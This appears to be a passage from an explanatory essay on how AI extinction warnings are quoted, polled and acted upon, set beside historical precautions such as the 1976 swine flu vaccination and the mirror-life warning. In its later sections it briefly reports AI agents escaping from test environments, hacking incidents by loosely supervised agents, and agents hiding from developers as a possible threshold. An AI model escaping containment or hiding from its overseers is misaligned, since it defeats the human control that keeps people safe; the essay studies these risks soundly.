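Some outlets changed the outcome that researchers had warned about. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Marks had written about extinction, but left out "or similarly bad outcomes". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, covered Christiano's statement under a headline about extinction, although Christiano had written that "most people could die" after a loss of control. Fortune (2026) softened Coxon's warning, summarizing it as AI that "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade, which could describe a danger to a few people.

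Conditions are easy to lose when people quote a warning, because they are often in a different sentence from the frightening part. Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment. He then said that most people could die if that happened. Axios printed both conditions, but anyone who quotes only the part about most people dying presents a conditional claim as an unconditional prediction.

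GDN Online reported Hubinger's view of present models and noted that he had not explained how AI might wipe people out. The computer scientist Cal Newport left out that caveat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guessed that Hubinger meant agents like those in the summer's hacking incidents, which run for days with powerful tools and little supervision, but Hubinger had said he was worried about future superintelligence. Newport's title also presented a warning about an accident as a threat. His main proposal, that companies stop making this kind of agent more powerful, could still be a good one, since he thinks it would hardly reduce their revenue.

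Adding a condition that the speaker did not state is also a mistake. Hubinger's 10% covers the whole decade, whether or not superintelligence arrives. If he thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving and was the only source of the risk, his estimate given its arrival would be 20%. In that case, a reporter who tried to be careful by writing "if superintelligence arrives, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone" would halve his estimate.

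These examples come from a handful of outlets, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it did.

### Sincerity, reach and truth

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that some people accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. The three reporters disagree, because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened to them over several months. Dame Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing", but she also said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values.

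According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his shares, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence that money did not motivate him, but it does not apply to colleagues who stayed. It shows that Coxon was sincere, but a sincere warning can still be wrong, and a company could use a true one as marketing.

A speaker's position can also make a warning milder, since an insider may know more than the public but be less free to say it. Readers of Christiano's statement debated whether he had softened his language because he was becoming a director of OpenAI. One reader still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

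In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but no one has shown that the process can sustain itself without people directing it. He compares this to biology, where chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. His argument is a reason to doubt that runaway improvement is close, but it does not directly contradict Hubinger, who was giving the chance of something that might happen within ten years.

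Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). All three made similar arguments, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience for an explanation. By September, most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and Anthropic employees had publicly backed Coxon. An availability cascade, in which people treat each repetition of a claim as further support for it, may then have added to the views. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, as Lichtenberg points out, so the number of views is no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike or Sharma.

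### What the public says

Soon afterwards, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing so on their own.

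The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll of 2,064 American adults, which the research firm Public First conducted for *Politico* on 13–15 September. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of this risk believe their own warnings, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

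CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Public First poll seems to conflict with this because it asked people to choose between pausing development, which 48% wanted, and continuing, which 31% wanted. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some people probably choose a pause because the poll doesn't offer a slowdown.

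None of these answers is a probability. One person may be "very concerned" about a 1% chance of extinction because they have young children, while another may be "not so concerned" about a 20% chance because they expect it after their death. The words "moderate" and "significant" can also mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Even a number would be hard to interpret, because the college graduates' answers in the 2022 tournament's surveys changed a lot with the format and examples.

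People who are concerned about extinction from AI may still give other issues higher priority. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Respondents can call any number of things a priority, so these results don't measure how much extinction matters to them. To learn that about voters, a pollster would have to ask what they would give up to prevent extinction, or have them rank it against wages and health care.

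The September polls also cannot show that Coxon's warning caused the concern, since there was no comparison of answers to the same questions before and after it. Some opinions seem to have barely moved. On another Quinnipiac question, 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested more directly whether a warning changes minds, by surveying the audience at an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Both researchers took part in the event. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that superhuman AI would cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, moderated the event and questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

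About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it.

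| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense, since they had heard fewer of the arguments. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But an effective speaker can also make an audience more confident of something false. Testing a second audience with a sceptical speaker would help separate the two explanations. If newcomers in that audience moved 12 points the other way,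 the change would reflect the speaker more than the strength of the evidence.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk did not persuade them. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous.

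The final median of 70% is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Suppose someone gives that a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 70% if it happens and 10% if governments step in. Their overall estimate is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, or 40%.

### Distraction and distress

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about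 catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both at once. Quinnipiac's results fit it, since more Americans feared misuse by people than feared autonomous agents, even after three weeks of news about extinction. But parliaments have limited hours for debate and foundations have limited budgets, so extinction could still displace other subjects there, and an experiment with headlines cannot test whether it does.

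Much less is known about distress. The Harvard survey measured probability, confidence and priority, but not anxiety. The 38% who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned may include both people who lose sleep over AI and people who had hardly thought about it before the poll. In the comments on Newport's essay, one reader described feeling appalled and powerless, and another advised people to prepare for extinction that might come within minutes. These comments show that some people react strongly, but commenters are not a representative sample. To measure how much harm warnings do, researchers would need to show them to a randomly chosen group and compare its anxiety, sleep and ability to work with another group's over several weeks.

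Until someone does this, speakers should treat distress as a possible harm and reduce it where they can do so without hiding the danger. Someone who needs to know that AI might cause extinction rarely needs a vivid account of how people would die. A warning may also be easier to bear if it gives frightened people something to do.

### How to state the risk

A public estimate should include the condition, the date, the outcome, the basis for the number and what could change it. Christiano's statement includes most of these. He stated his conditions, gave two deadlines and named measures that companies could take, such as slowing development and sharing evidence about risk. He also described his figures as subjective beliefs, "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". But the sentence with the numbers does not name the outcome, so readers have to infer from the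 rest of the statement that he probably meant loss of control.

An imaginary researcher who followed all five rules might write:

> I think there is a 50% chance that by the end of 2036 companies will build AI that is far better than people at research. If they do, I think there is a 20% chance that it will kill most people by then. That makes 10% overall. This is my own judgement, based on laboratory tests and arguments about how companies train AI, not on a count of past cases. My estimate has moved between 5% and 20% this year. I would lower it to 6% if governments required independent safety tests before companies could build such systems.

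Giving both the 20% and the 10% makes them harder to confuse. The range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Readers learn from the last sentence which policy the researcher thinks would help and by how much, so they can dispute the policy's effect without having to accept the 10%.

Most reports will quote only one sentence, so that sentence should make sense alone, as in "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill most people by the end of 2036." Someone who calls the danger negligible should likewise say which outcome they mean, by what date, whether they assume that very powerful AI never arrives, and what evidence would change their mind.

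## How institutions have acted before there was proof

Someone who warns of a danger can leave the response to others, but a health agency, research funder or government has to decide what to do, even if it decides to do nothing. In each of the five cases below, institutions had to make that decision about a catastrophe that had not happened and might never happen.

| Case | Fear | Probability stated at the time | Who decided | Cost | Outcome |
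|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic like that of 1918 | "Unknown" officially, mostly 2% to 20% in private | President Ford, advised by health officials | About $135 million and some 400 cases of paralysis | No pandemic |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Engineered bacteria that spread disease | None | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health | Delays to some research | No known outbreak |
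| Mirror life, 2024 | Bacteria that immune systems cannot fight | None | Biologists and research funders | Little so far | Nobody has made it |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025 | Destruction of a city in 2032 | Up to 3.1% | Space agencies, under rules agreed beforehand | Mainly telescope time | It will miss the Earth |
| AI, since 2023 | Loss of control or extinction | From near 0% to 99% | Companies, legislatures, regulators and courts | Unknown | Unknown |

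### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught an unfamiliar influenza virus, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. By March, investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs that as many as 500 had caught the virus, but no human spread anywhere else. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the government's response in *The Swine Flu Affair*, at the request of a later health secretary.

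A committee of vaccine experts met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody gave a number aloud or separated the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would then prove as deadly as in 1918. A member who put both chances at 2% would estimate a 0.04% chance of another 1918, while one who put both at 20% would estimate 4%. The two could vote for the same vaccine without discovering that their estimates differed by a factor of 100.

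Officials expressed less uncertainty as the advice moved up the government. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews then told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough. No politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had seemed too small to act on. This is probability neglect with a political motive as well as an emotional one.

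President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly. One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but the officials who drew up the guest list left him out. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted staying silent. That afternoon, 24 March, Ford announced he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

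Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received a shot by mid-December. In that time doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. They also found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 cases among 40 million people. The CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* gives the same rate, from a 2003 scientific review.

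The absence of a pandemic does not make the decision bad. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so the government had to order it quickly, but it did not have to decide in the same fortnight to inject everyone. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for tying the two decisions together. Sencer's staff had considered storing the vaccine, but they feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond, since a shot takes two weeks to work.

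A rough calculation shows what was at stake in this dispute. Suppose that vaccinating in advance would save 10,000 lives in a pandemic, that waiting for a second outbreak would save only 7,000, and that the shots themselves would kill 20 people. If the chance of a pandemic is *p*, vaccinating in advance is better when

10,000*p* − 20 > *p* × (7,000 − 20),

that is, when *p* is above about 0.7%. With these invented numbers, the experts' private estimates in March justified a plan to vaccinate early. By October, after months without another outbreak, the probability might well have fallen below 0.7%, and then waiting would have been better. The calculation leaves out money and public trust, which would also favour waiting.

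Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet did a more careful analysis in 1976, using anonymous estimates from experts. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic and a cost of one dollar per person, they found that offering the vaccine to everyone did not bring the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. Based on these estimates, a large programme was reasonable, but the universal one Ford announced was probably too large.

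The programme's leaders defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but they still think health officials should do too much rather than too little when people might die, because unneeded vaccine costs far less than a pandemic. This is a strong argument for making the vaccine but a weaker one for injecting it, because vaccination exposed healthy people to a risk that nobody had measured.

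### A pause that ended

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had yet come to harm, but in July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter did not estimate how likely the experiments were to cause harm.

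The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They sorted experiments into classes of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each class to precautions. The strictest precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them within three years.

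New evidence helped justify the change. In a high-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Laboratories around the world have since done enormous numbers of such experiments with lighter precautions, and no outbreak is known to have resulted. Most of this work was therefore probably never very dangerous.

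The pause was still a sensible choice given what biologists knew in 1974. It covered a small part of the field, lasted about seven months and gave them time to think. The rules that followed are harder to judge. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the rules had held back research on tumour viruses for no good reason. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. Most people at Asilomar were deciding how dangerous their own experiments were, and they wanted to resume them.

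### An organism that does not exist

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might escape immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Most viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

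They gave no probability. Most of them had started out sceptical, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, so they were less likely to be looking for a reason to stop. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life, and recommended that nobody do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They did not ask for new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

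Not making mirror bacteria would sacrifice little. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that, unlike nuclear technology, they seem to offer no substantial benefit. The harm might be irreversible, so even a low probability of it would justify not making them. Carnegie Endowment also notes that a German government advisory committee examined the warning independently and supported its main findings.

In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones, and he doubts the value of sounding an alarm so long before the technology exists. At a 2025 meeting described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 27% of participants wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a ban at that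 stage and 42% were unsure. Although they disagreed about a ban, 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

The risk from mirror life could have been neglected. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million towards creating mirror cells in 2019. The 2024 warning began inside one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in its biosecurity group proposed looking into the danger, and that the foundation began funding research on it in 2019.

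Several American funders have since refused to support work to create mirror life. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but none was in place by February 2026. Some of the scientists who wrote the warning argued in Think Global Health that scientists' voluntary restraint must become lasting policy. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing. No group was known to be trying to make it. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that its creation was still 10 to 30 years away.

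Researchers are using the time to measure the risk rather than only argue about it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has run simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It has also proposed laboratory tests of whether immune systems would detect the bacteria, which could be done without building them. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life. If immune systems recognise mirror molecules well, the case for a ban will weaken.

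### An asteroid that crossed the threshold

In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres wide with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have destroyed a city. NASA's estimate of the chance passed 1% in January, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% six days later.

The asteroid's path never changed. At first, astronomers knew only that it would pass somewhere along a very long line that included the Earth. If every point on the line is equally likely and the Earth covers a hundredth of it, the chance of a collision is 1%. When new observations shorten the line to a third of its length and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When more observations shorten the line enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

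Space agencies had agreed years earlier on what to do at each level of risk. If an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact, an international warning network notifies governments. If the object is also wider than 50 metres, a second group starts to consider missions to deflect it. The agencies recommend preparations on the ground only when the chance is above 10%. The network sent its notice within days of the estimate passing 1%, and astronomers pointed more telescopes at the asteroid, but nobody evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft.

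This was a good decision, and it would have been equally good if the asteroid had turned out to be heading for Earth. At 3.1%, about 97 of every 100 such alerts should end with a miss. This case is also the easiest of the five, because the risk, like Bennu's, was not speculative, and astronomers knew better observations would soon settle the question.

### AI before and after the incidents

The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was about a speculative harm and contained no probability, date or proposed measure. People with very different estimates could therefore sign it, but signing committed them to nothing specific.

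Several AI companies have since published safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model has certain abilities, called thresholds. Most of the harms these policies address have not happened. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown that the model could. Like the scientists who warned about mirror life, the company treated a lack of reassurance as a reason to act.

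Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it can meet through either observed or expected progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had given some measured support for this expectation, estimating that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But faster progress is only one condition for a catastrophe, so this is weak evidence of how likely the whole chain of conditions is.

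A threshold based on expectations gives a company time to prepare, which matters if a dangerous ability could arrive between tests. It is also harder for outsiders to check. Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Publishing that evidence may be hazardous, but readers cannot judge for themselves.

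Governments have acted mainly in response to incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, calling the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including records of safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, whose agents had escaped from test environments.

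A lawsuit by Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups relies much more on speculative harm. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to block further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity. The court will have to decide what such warnings prove, a question that the federal judge who dismissed the case against the Large Hadron Collider did not reach.

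Three proposals in the US Congress respond both to harm that has already happened and to harm that has not. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that harm other people, which resembles what happened in the summer. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, which makes sense mainly as a response to something that has not happened yet. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

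Incidents are easier to act on because investigators have documents, victims and a sequence of events to work with. But a penalty for one break-in does not necessarily reduce the chance of extinction, and better monitoring of agents may not solve alignment. A government that waits for incidents is also relying on the early ones being small.

It is too soon to say whether these decisions were good. Strict limits on AI, unlike a ban on mirror life, could mean giving up large benefits. And unlike with swine flu, there is no agreed way to tell whether the danger from AI is growing or fading, although the test incidents provide some evidence about particular steps.

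### Why the record is hard to read

A successful precaution and an unnecessary one can look the same afterwards. Suppose there are 100 unrelated threats, each with a 5% chance of being real. If institutions act on all of them and every precaution works, no disasters occur, and critics can point to 100 apparent false alarms. If institutions ignore all of them, about five disasters follow, and people will remember those as obvious mistakes while forgetting the other threats that came to nothing.

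Looking at people or places without the precaution can sometimes reveal the difference. About four in five Americans did not get a swine flu shot, and the virus did not spread among them either, so the vaccine probably did not prevent a pandemic. Recombinant DNA research continued safely after the rules were loosened. No such comparison exists for mirror life, and if it is never made, nobody will learn directly whether it would have been dangerous.

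Sencer and Millar recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic in its presentation. But Sencer's memorandum, as Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce it, opens with a list of facts that links the new virus to the pandemic of 1918–19 and its 450,000 American deaths.

Famous cases are a skewed sample. Writers often discuss the swine flu programme because it embarrassed a president, and Asilomar because scientists are proud of it. Few people write books about quiet successes or warnings that officials ignored without consequence. In all five cases here, somebody acted or proposed to act, so the selection could also make overreaction seem more common than neglect.

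The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan is a case of neglect. In 2008 engineers at the plant's operator calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. Managers doubted the earthquake scenario behind the figure and asked for more study. In March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. The managers had a speculative estimate and waited for a better one, as Ford's critics wished he had done, but they left the plant largely as it was in the meantime, whereas Ford could have had the vaccine made while he waited.

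Counting the false alarms and neglected dangers in these cases therefore cannot give the odds for AI. The cases are more useful as evidence about how to make decisions that people can later correct.

### Making a precaution easier to correct

**Thresholds set in advance.** The asteroid rules let agencies respond quickly without first arguing about whether 1% was alarming. In 1976 nobody answered Alexander's question about when to stop, so the plan did not change when months passed without swine flu. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the government could have made the vaccine but held off on mass vaccination until a second outbreak of a stated size.

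A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. When another swine flu spread in 2009, critics quoted by Inside Story blamed the World Health Organization's response on "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans" and objected that its definition of a pandemic no longer required widespread severe disease. For AI, results of agreed tests, or events such as agents hiding from their developer, would be better thresholds than a probability of extinction because they are easier to verify. Someone would still have to check that these results or events are related to the danger.

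Some precautions are easier to reverse than the actions they postpone. Stored vaccine can still be used later, but an injection cannot be undone. The 1974 letter postponed experiments that scientists could do later, whereas an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. This is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before releasing a model for download than before offering it as a service. Delay can also have irreversible effects, such as when people die for lack of a treatment or a careless rival gets ahead.

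**Expiry dates and reviews.** The evidence on these is thinner. The recombinant DNA pause led to a meeting where scientists had to decide what would replace it, and the pause ended. Officials suspended swine flu vaccination to give themselves time to study the paralysis cases, but mass vaccination never resumed. Congress's audit office later recommended that health officials set points at which to re-evaluate any programme based on very limited data.

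An automatic end date suits a delay meant to gather information, such as a year of testing for an AI system. It suits a ban on mirror life less well, because mirror organisms will become easier to make as technology improves, and the ban might lapse just when it starts to matter. Adamala and colleagues instead recommend regular reviews of the safeguards, which can tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

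**Separating the estimate from the decision.** Sencer assessed the risk, chose the response and wrote the memorandum that presented both as a single decision, so officials above him could not see how much of his advice was science. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend having scientists from outside the field check the reasoning and asking people with practical experience what could go wrong. Sencer and Millar call risk assessment and risk management separate functions, but say policymakers must understand both. Work on asteroids is divided this way, with astronomers calculating the odds of an impact and governments deciding how to respond.

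AI companies often estimate the danger of their own models and decide whether those models have met a threshold. Because they also profit from releasing the models, they have a reason to choose low estimates. Outside evaluators such as METR can reduce this conflict of interest if they see the important evidence and can publish their conclusions, but they do not remove it while the company controls their access.

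Officials may face experts who refuse to give a number, as Mathews and Ford did when they wanted one from Sencer and his superior. In that case, Neustadt and Fineberg advise asking what evidence would change the recommended course, and what the new course would be. An expert who will not choose between 2% and 20% may still be able to say what would have to happen by October to justify vaccinating everyone, and what would justify keeping the vaccine in storage.
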